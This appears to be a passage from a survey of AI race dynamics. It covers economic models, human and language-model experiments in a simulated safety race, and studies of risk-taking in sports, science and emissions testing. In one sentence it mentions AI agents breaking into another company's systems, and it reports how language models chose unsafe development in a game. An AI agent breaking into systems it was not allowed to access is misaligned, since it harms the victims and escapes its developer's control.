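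A merger between the last two firms ends the race but may not delay a dangerous release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare two competing firms with a merged pair that maximizes joint profit. Each firm can deploy its AI immediately, which wins it a larger share of the market and reveals whether the AI is safe, or test it privately first. Competition can make both deploy too early. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a head start is most valuable if both AIs turn out to be safe, and similar technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together. But if private tests are unreliable, each firm may hold back and let the other find out by releasing its AI to the public. A merged firm has no rival to wait for, so it might deploy earlier than two competing firms would. Choi and colleagues find that society is often better off with no early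 deployment when a catastrophe would do great harm.

The gap a merger affects depends on who the rivals are. If two Chinese developers merged and pooled their computing power, there would be one fewer developer, but the American lead might shrink. A merger between two leading American developers could lengthen that lead. It could also leave the other American companies further behind, or leave the merged company with a single strong rival at home.

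## Experiments with human and AI players

The models so far predict what racers would do if each chose its best response to the others. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying people to compete in a small simulated race. The experiment closest to AI development did not set the gap between players, so it is weak evidence about close races. An older experiment on innovation assigned positions at random, but its players had no precautions to skip.

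### A race between two strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs to run competing companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points that round, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

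The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for instance, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A loser never faced a setback and lost nothing from the winner's, so this race has no shared disaster.

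The table gives a player's average points for the whole race.

| Player's strategy and rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, always choosing Unsafe earns the most points on average, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to always choosing Safe or always choosing Unsafe does best by matching the rival, so there are two equilibria, as in the Trust case of Roussel and colleagues. But players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe during a race. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race wins by half a step at a 10%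 risk, and expects about 99 points instead of the 59 from always choosing Safe. Level rivals in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues have the same incentive, because a small cut in safety is enough to win there too.

### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

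They then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correcting for the number of comparisons). The 10% group also differed from the others in other ways because the researchers recruited it later. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60% and 43% of the group with a maximum risk of 90%. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk.

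Real players changed their behaviour with risk far less than the theory of the game predicts. An evolutionary model with standard settings, in which players copy strategies that earn more, predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model fits the real players best when imitation hardly depends on earnings, which makes most of the behaviour in the model random. Many of the race models have similar thresholds, at which a slightly higher risk turns a careless racer into a careful one. If developers are like these players, they will respond to danger more gradually than the models predict.

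Part of the reason may be that Unsafe choices carry no risk for a player who is going to lose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and never risks a setback. With a maximum risk of 90%, this strategy earns about 17 points in a nine-round race, while choosing Unsafe in every round earns about 7.

### Whether falling behind made players less careful

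After these failures, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 of the participants made from the second round on. The clearest was that players copied their rivals, choosing Unsafe more often in the round after the rival did (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

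This supports models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's, such as Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. The 2013 model cannot represent this, because teams choose their precautions only once. The coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in the kind of regression the researchers preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of carelessness. That figure may be too low, since two players who copy each other also end up similarly careless.

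The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step of lead lowered the chance of choosing Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.30 (p = 0.048). For a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, one more step of lead would lower that chance to 43%. When the regression omits players' first-round choices, the coefficient is −0.24 and is not significant (p = 0.113).

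The sign of the effect also depends on the player's own last move. The next table gives the sum of the published coefficients for each case. A negative sum means that players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe.

| Choices in the previous round | First-round choice included | First-round choice left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
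| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

After an Unsafe move, being ahead made a player more likely to choose Unsafe again. This was probably the more common situation, since players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. A simpler regression that estimates one effect of position for all four cases gives a small positive effect, so leaders were, if anything, slightly less careful on average. Leaders and laggards behave as they do in the 2013 model in the first row, but not in the last two.

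The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than the evidence supports. Every pair started level and both companies moved at the same speed, so a player could get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival. Leaders were therefore the players who had been less careful so far, and the data don't show how they would have behaved if they had been behind. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this difference between leaders and laggards, but probably not all of it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the finding came from exploratory analysis and that their regressions show associations, not causes.

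Fear of falling behind is also only one possible motive for choosing Unsafe. Players who were behind had a financial reason to choose it, because it paid more in each round and carried no risk unless they went on to win.

Even a firm result of this kind would not show whether close races are more dangerous. The regression compares the behavior of players who are ahead with that of players who are behind, and it treats the effect as linear. A wider gap would then make the leader more careful and the laggard less careful by the same amount, so the regression cannot show whether a pair takes more risk when the players are level. Testing that would require giving some pairs a small gap and others a large one. The players in this experiment also all had the same potential speed, whereas the gap in the 2013 model is a difference in ability that exists before anyone makes a choice.

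### Experiments that assigned positions

In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014, published in a journal in 2018) randomly assigned positions to 86 participants, mostly students in Zurich, who played a version of the step-by-step innovation game. A player could buy up to an 80% chance of moving one step forward, at a cost that rose steeply with the chance. The leader earned 200 points a period and the laggard nothing. Level players earned 100 each in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition. Laggards also got 30 percentage points added to their chance of success for free, to represent copying.

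Before the game started, each player decided how much to invest if they started level and how much if they started one step behind. The computer then drew the starting position. The researchers analysed only these first-period decisions because chance alone set the positions in that period.

Competition made level players invest more. In games with a 10% chance of ending after each period, they invested enough for about a 38% chance of success under full competition and 28% without competition. In games with an 80% chance of ending, the figures were about 27% and 21%. Players who were behind invested less under competition, especially when the game was likely to end soon, because catching up brought no immediate profit. Both results match the theory, and random assignment makes them much stronger evidence for the escape-competition effect than the British patent data.

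The players also invested more than the payoffs justified. In the game that usually ended quickly, a player trying to maximize points would have bought a chance of roughly 20% under full competition and 10% without it. If people in close contests push harder than is good for them, models that assume racers calculate perfectly may understate how hard developers push.

But the experiment is limited as evidence about AI safety. Players chose only how much money to spend, and nothing they did was dangerous. A player who was ahead also could not invest until the player behind had caught up, so the experiment could not test how careful or aggressive a leader is, which matters most in the 2013 model.

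In a second experiment, 118 participants played for 50 periods and took turns investing, including when they were ahead. More competition reduced the time pairs spent level and raised total innovation. This supports the point that how level the field is depends partly on how hard the competitors try.

Other laboratory contests let players take gambles instead of spending money. In Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), two players each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. Their model predicts that the choices depend on the size of one player's lead and on whether the two gambles tend to succeed or fail together, and the players mostly behaved as predicted. If both gambles will have the same result, a leader can protect its position by copying the laggard's gamble. For example, two AI developers that bet on the same untried training method would stay equally far apart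 whether or not it worked. If they bet on different methods, the laggard would have a better chance of overtaking.

*Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) reports an experiment in which any risk was excessive. Participants took less risk as they gained experience, but still too much. They seemed to learn by trial and error without understanding the contest's strategy. Developers in a race that ends with one powerful AI would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

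Fernández Domingos and Han review older experiments and conclude that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. This agrees with the theory that players who are behind take more risk. The results also vary with the rules of the contest, the players' gender and whether they have won or lost before. Few of these experiments had players race over many rounds to develop a technology, with risky moves that both speed up progress and build up danger.

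### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against copies of itself. They also reran the regression on the human data and got almost exactly the published coefficients, so the original calculations are sound even if their interpretation is doubtful.

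The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round, and each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
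| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Google's Gemini models responded to the risk as the theory predicts, but less sharply. OpenAI's two models hardly responded. Anthropic's models were among the more careful. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 played it 33% of the time. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

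That is close to the best joint outcome, because two players earn more in total by both staying Safe once the maximum risk is above about 13%. Playing against a copy may have helped, since two copies tend to make the same choice and neither is likely to be exploited when it plays Safe. The people in the original experiment played against strangers.

The language models also behaved much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while every Opus 5 player showed one of two, both starting with a round in which neither side chose Unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the information that a statistical model used to predict its choices, compared with 48% for people.

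A player's lead or deficit in steps accounted for 14% of the information in the human case and 44% for GPT-5-nano. So in this analysis, too, people paid more attention to what their rival had just done than to who was ahead. The result is only a rough guide, because the statistical model predicted human choices little better than guessing would.

It is also unclear whether the language models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but not to the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. Since one sentence in the prompt can change the results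 that much, these simulations are poor evidence about what human executives would do, though they are better evidence about how AI systems might act if a developer let them make such choices.

### Races with more than two companies

The same study includes races between three, four and five companies, but only with OpenAI's two small models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither became steadily less careful as rivals were added, whereas teams in the 2013 model usually do. However, adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

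GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. But when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 63% for leaders, 54% in the middle and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to get into the lead. The same problem affects the human data. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in every position. Tied companies count as leaders, so these figures also can't be used to compare a level race with one that has a clear leader.

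The evidence on how the number of competitors affects human players comes from contests without any danger. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds on one-period patent races. With more contestants, each person invested less, but total investment rose. If skimping on safety is like investment, each developer would skimp less in a larger field. That is the opposite of what the 2013 model usually predicts, and closer to Polborn's result. But the comparison may not hold, because investing more costs a developer money, whereas skimping on safety can save money.

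### Role-playing games

Simulation games are less controlled than laboratory experiments but are meant to be closer to real decisions. Players act as governments and companies developing AI over several imagined years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from what the organisers of one such game saw while running it. Players can negotiate, make agreements and break them, which most of the models and laboratory races do not allow. A game can therefore reveal moves that a modeller has overlooked.

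It is much harder to learn from such a game whether close races are more dangerous. Many things change at once during play, so if two level teams cut corners, nobody can separate the effect of being level from the effects of personalities and earlier events in the game. The organisers also write the rules that decide how risky it is to rush, so their own beliefs about AI races shape how the games end. To isolate the effect of the gap, they would need to run the same scenario many times with similar players and change only how far ahead the leader starts.

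## Risk-taking in close contests outside AI

Professional athletes compete many times under the same rules, and the gaps between them are on public record. This gives researchers thousands of contests with varying gaps, which role-playing games lack. Scientists racing to publish and garages competing for customers leave similar records. But these gaps aren't random, so close rivals may differ from distant ones in ways that also affect how much risk they take.

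### Rivals close behind and rivals close in front

Drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, earn points in each race towards a season championship. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, counted how many rivals were close enough in the standings to overtake each driver, and how many each driver was close enough to overtake. They used crashes as a measure of risky driving. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were close behind them in the standings, while rivals close in front made less difference. This fits the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when the second team is near.

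Crashes are an imperfect measure of risk-taking because another driver may cause them. Drivers with similar points probably have similar speeds too, so they may spend more of each race bunched together, where crashes are more likely however carefully they drive. Skill and prize money could also distort the comparison. Skilled drivers tend to have fewer accidents, and Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, found that differences in prize money affected how safely people drove in motor races.

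Weightlifting gives a cleaner measure, because lifters name the weight before each attempt. They get three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and only the heaviest successful lift of each kind counts towards their score. A heavier bar is worth more if the lifter succeeds, but success is less likely.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the same lifter's choices at different stages of the same competition, so differences in ability between lifters cannot explain the results. The table shows how much more weight they chose to lift when they were behind than when they were in first place.

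| Rank after the previous attempt | Extra weight (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 13 | 0.56 |

Risk-taking rises most between first and second place and between third and fourth. A leader has nothing to gain from a change in the ranking, and a lifter in fourth place is just outside the medals. Below seventeenth place, lifters choose weights about as cautiously as the leader does, presumably because a heavier bar would not get them near a medal.

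A lifter's earlier successes affect both the rank and the next choice, which can bias these figures. When Genakos and Pagliero correct for this, a lifter chooses at least 1.8 kg more in sixth place than in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the added weight lowers it by only about 2 points. Lifters who open cautiously could still distort the result, because they rank low early on and have strength in reserve, so they might add more weight later whatever their rank. Genakos and Pagliero control for the previous weight, which should remove much of this problem.

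Genakos and Pagliero also looked at how many kilograms separated lifters from their neighbours in the ranking. Compared with when both neighbours were close, lifters chose 1.2 kg more when the one above was close and the one below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less when the one above was far ahead and the one below was close. These comparisons rest on few cases, since both neighbours were close 90% of the time. Lifters also took more risk when over half the field was within 10 kg of them.

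A rival close behind made drivers less careful and lifters more careful, probably because the two kinds of risk have different effects. Aggressive driving gains time fairly reliably, at some risk of a crash, so a driver can use it to hold a position. An overambitious lift is a gamble, and a lifter who fails is easier to overtake. Skipping safety tests is more like aggressive driving, so the NASCAR result is the better guide to cutting corners on safety, although its measure of risk is worse.

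Leaders also failed more often at a given weight. A lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same lifter in first, and success rates were about 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that psychological pressure is the cause. In the race models, each developer chooses its safety level, but people working under pressure to protect a lead might also make unintended mistakes.

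### Scientists who may have a rival

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more of the credit. Teams upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. These scores measure the quality of a team's work regardless of the protein's importance.

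*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 newly solved structures from this archive. Hill and Stein expected the most promising proteins to attract the most rivals, so they predicted each structure's citations using facts that scientists knew before starting, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. They counted two teams as racing if they worked on nearly identical proteins at the same time and the losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's became public.

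Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to race over the promising ones. Scientists finished work on those proteins more than two months faster, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The measure of races misses any in which one team gave up early, so it probably understates how often scientists feared a rival.

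Promising proteins may also be harder to solve, but controlling for protein size hardly changed the estimates. Hill and Stein also studied publicly funded groups whose task is to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with over 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to hurry. If difficulty explained the poor quality, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. The groups may differ from ordinary laboratories in other ways, such as equipment or experience, but such a difference would explain the result only if it mattered more for promising proteins.

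In a separate survey of researchers in several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when a project seemed very competitive. Because competitiveness was varied at random, differences in project difficulty can't explain the result, but survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behavior.

None of this directly measures the gap between two teams. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists cannot see a rival's progress and know only how likely a rival is and how far apart the two might have started. If a rival is certainly at work and started at most a year before or after them, each extra month of care raises their chance of coming second by about 4 percentage points. If the two started at most six months apart, the increase is about 8 points. The model therefore predicts more rushing when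 rivals start closer together, but the main comparisons in the data are between proteins of different promise.

The stakes in these races are moderate. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If citations were all that mattered, losing would be about as bad as it is for a developer with an enmity of 0.2. In the example with a year's uncertainty, an extra month of care would reduce expected citations by less than 1%. Yet scientists hurried, which suggests that a race can lower the quality of the work even when the winner doesn't take everything.

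### Garages with more competitors

Some governments require cars to pass an emissions test and let private garages do the testing. A garage can please a customer by illegally passing a car that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

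The result is an association between the number of competitors and leniency, but garages in busy areas might test newer and cleaner cars, which would raise their pass rates without any leniency. The lost customers support the explanation that competition encourages leniency, because they give a garage with rivals a reason to fear failing a car. Bennett and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where rules restrict price competition, since a garage that cannot lower its price can still offer an easier test.

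This evidence concerns the number of rivals, not how evenly matched they are. It agrees with models in which developers take less care when there are more competitors, such as the 2013 model when nobody knows anybody's capability. But here customers see the corner-cutting and want it. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that loosens restrictions its users dislike, whereas a developer that skips internal safety tests gains speed without its customers noticing. More competitors also need not mean more misconduct. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response.

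### When one competitor is far ahead

Golf offers a test of how a large gap in ability affects competitors. For years Tiger Woods was so much better than other professionals that his entry in a tournament sharply reduced everyone else's chance of winning. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, found that other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when he played, and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect depended on how well Woods was playing.

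According to Kellogg Insight, the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, Brown found no evidence that players lost strokes by taking more risks, and concluded that they did not try as hard. That would be the discouragement effect. The finding is also mild evidence against the idea that laggards gamble, since golfers who were likely to lose could have attempted riskier shots. But the strongest players choose which tournaments to enter, so courses and fields may have differed when Woods took part.

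Later work has cast doubt on the result. *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* repeats the test on men's and women's golf and adds men's and women's alpine skiing. Its estimates for men's golf are close to Brown's but not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it finds little robust evidence of the effect in any of the four sports. Other critics argue that the finding comes from a flaw in Brown's research design and disappears once the design is corrected.

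A rival explanation is that Woods unsettled his playing partners. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) estimates that players paired with him between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.462 strokes a round worse than normal, while the effect on the rest of the field was much smaller. But Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009), using the tour's nearly random pairings, found no harm from playing alongside him. The golf studies can't settle whether a dominant leader makes others try less, and they did not measure anything like precautions.

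### Who took the most risk

The table sets the five main studies side by side.

| Study | What varied | Who took more risk or less care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bothner and colleagues | Number of rivals within reach in the standings | Drivers with many rivals close behind |
| Genakos and Pagliero | Rank and distance during a competition | Lifters a few places behind the leader |
| Hill and Stein | How likely a protein was to attract rivals | Scientists on the most promising proteins |
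| Bennett and colleagues | Number of competing garages | Garages with more competitors |
| Brown | Presence of a much stronger player | No sign of extra risk, possibly less effort |

Only the two studies of racing drivers and weightlifters measured closeness as a small gap in capability. Both found more risk-taking where competitors were bunched together, but the drivers who took more risks were defending a position, while the lifters were trying to gain one.

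Other evidence on competitors who are behind mostly resembles the weightlifting results. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies finding that investment funds doing badly at mid-year made riskier investments, and that losing football teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. Lifters' extra risk-taking fades below sixth place, which also fits *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a laggard gambles only if it has some chance of winning from behind. But the weightlifting study did not compare level pairs with uneven ones, so it cannot show whether exactly level rivals are safer.

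### How these contests differ from an AI race

A NASCAR season has dozens of races, and a lifter who fails one attempt usually gets another, so competitors can learn how much risk is worth taking and correct their mistakes. In protein research, later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, so the damage was mainly the cost of the repeated work. Hill and Stein put that cost at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. If a race to powerful AI ends in a disaster, it may be impossible to redo the work.

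The harm also falls on different people. Lifters and drivers suffer much of the harm from their own failures, unlike an AI developer whose system causes a disaster, yet close competition still led them to take more risk. Garages and structural biologists mostly harm others, but the harm from a polluting car or a poor-quality protein structure is small. A developer that feared losing everything might be more cautious than any garage, but none of these studies involves a danger large enough to show whether people hold back when they face one.

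Finally, drivers and lifters can see their positions on a scoreboard, but AI developers cannot see one another's unreleased models, so one might not notice that a rival had caught up. Structural biologists are in a similar position, because they usually learn about a competing team only when it publishes. Believing that another team might be close was enough to make them hurry.

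## How far the models fit AI developers

Published test scores for released models are the closest thing AI developers have to a scoreboard, and by mid-2026 they put the two leading developers almost level. Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, two rivals this close would take very few precautions unless they hardly cared which of them won. Some of those assumptions fit the industry poorly, and most of the mismatches make level rivals more careful than the model predicts.

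### How close the field is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The AI news site The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

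These figures count models, so a developer that overtakes its own model adds to the total. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead at the end of March 2025, OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later, and o3-pro then replaced o3. Only two of those four changes moved the lead between companies, so companies stay ahead longer than individual models do.

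The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points corresponds roughly to a length of time. The table shows both for recent models from six developers, using Epoch's scores from the summer of 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Approximate time behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
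| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |

The race looks level between the top two developers and much less so below them. The lag times may be somewhat too long, since Epoch AI finds that an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models since January 2026 amounted to a lag of only four months.

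The number of competitors is easier to measure, but it is a weaker guide to the race. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Use of leading AI models is spread over a dozen providers and scores about 1,150, roughly what nearly nine equal firms would score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But a provider can win many customers with cheap models and never compete to build the most powerful one, so there are probably fewer serious racers than the score suggests. Akimitsu also cites economists who warn that a concentration score does not by itself show how much market power firms have.

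### One prize or many

In the 2013 model, the race ends when one team wins the only prize. The competition between AI developers has continued through all 17 changes of lead. A company that loses the lead may lose some customers for a few weeks, and it can win them back with its next release. Losing one round is therefore a mild setback, like losing to a rival toward whom a team feels little enmity. In the 2013 formula, even close rivals are careful when enmity is low, so a close race is less dangerous if there are many small prizes.

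*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that a short lead may be worth little. When three developers are level, each has a 33% chance of winning the commercial prize. A developer with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance. By the same formula, a lead of seven weeks raises the chance only to 36%. Like the model's other results, these figures are not estimates of what a lead is really worth.

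The race could still come to have a single prize. Anthropic watches for a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The first developer to build such a model might use it to widen its lead over everyone else. Developers who expect this have a reason to race now, even if today's leads are worth little. The single-prize assumption may therefore fit developers' expectations better than it fits the present market.

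### What developers know about their rivals

In the 2013 model, the gap affects precautions only when developers can see it. AI developers can see it only in part, because the public scores in the table have wide margins of error. Epoch's interval is 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5. Each interval is as wide as about ten months of progress, while the gap between the two models is about a week. Some of the error is probably common to both scores, which would make the comparison a little more precise than it appears from the intervals. Still, neither company could tell from these numbers which was ahead.

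The scores also leave out AI models that a company keeps private. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes it harder for firms to slow down together.

AI developers are therefore somewhere between the private and public cases, and their precautions depend partly on guesses about the gap. This weakens the link between the real gap and their precautions, but it does not make either developer safer in general.

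### When safety slows a developer down

The models assume that every precaution slows a developer down. Developers use the same chips for safety work and capability research, but they also use chips to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. If every developer had to use 25% for safety, the developers in the model would take the chips from customers. They would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

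More effective safety research would have a similar side effect. If it produced knowledge 25% faster and the developers kept their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. This resembles the risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, although here the improvement still leaves everyone safer. Gan's developers give up customers easily because the income from them has no value in the model. A real company needs that income to pay for its chips, so it would probably take more of the resources for extra safety from research.

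Other precautions save more time than they take. A company whose system harms people may lose customers, face lawsuits or attract new rules, and each of these slows it down more than testing would have. For example, OpenAI lost time through carelessness when it paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Laws also change developers' incentives, because a precaution that every developer has to take gives none of them an advantage. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the companies' voluntary safety policies have become a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

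When safety measures recover their cost, a close race does not reduce safety and may even improve it, since evenly matched rivals have more reason to avoid a costly mistake. But the race models are about rare catastrophes, and customers and courts do little to deter developers from risking those.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, sorts precautions into two lists. The first has measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, including filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and payments to outsiders who find ways around those filters. The second has measures that the whole industry should take but that Anthropic won't promise to take alone. For the most capable systems, one of these is security good enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing them. A racing model with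 cheap and expensive precautions would predict this split in a close race, because developers would keep only the cheap ones.

### Choices that developers can take back

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, whereas real developers choose again with every new AI model and can also rewrite the rules they use to choose. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of the changes after the first were small.

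The freedom to revise a policy can push the result either way. It lets a developer slow down on condition that its rivals do too, which the level firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need in order to restrain each other. But it also gives rivals less reason to rely on the developer's promises. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed it to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026, about two and a half years later.

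### Who bears the harm

In the 2013 model, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Anthropic similarly describes the largest risks as depending on what several developers do, not on any one of them. But in a smaller accident, such as a developer's system breaking into another company's computers, the developer and the victim bear the losses, and the developer's rivals may gain.

The same reasoning that gave the 2013 formula can show how much this matters. The following is an extension of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose that a disaster hurts only the team that causes it, and that the other team can then carry on towards the prize. Let v be the value of that opportunity, where a safe win is worth 1. As before, s is the leader's safety level and e is enmity. The second team expects s − gap if it overtakes. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e) + (1 − s)v,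 because it now gains something when the leader fails. It is indifferent when

s = (gap + v)/(e + v).

With enmity at 1, a gap of 0.1 and v at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.1. Two level rivals choose 0.33 instead of 0. They have less reason to undercut each other on safety because letting a careless rival go first is no longer a complete loss. A smaller gap still makes the race more dangerous, but by less.

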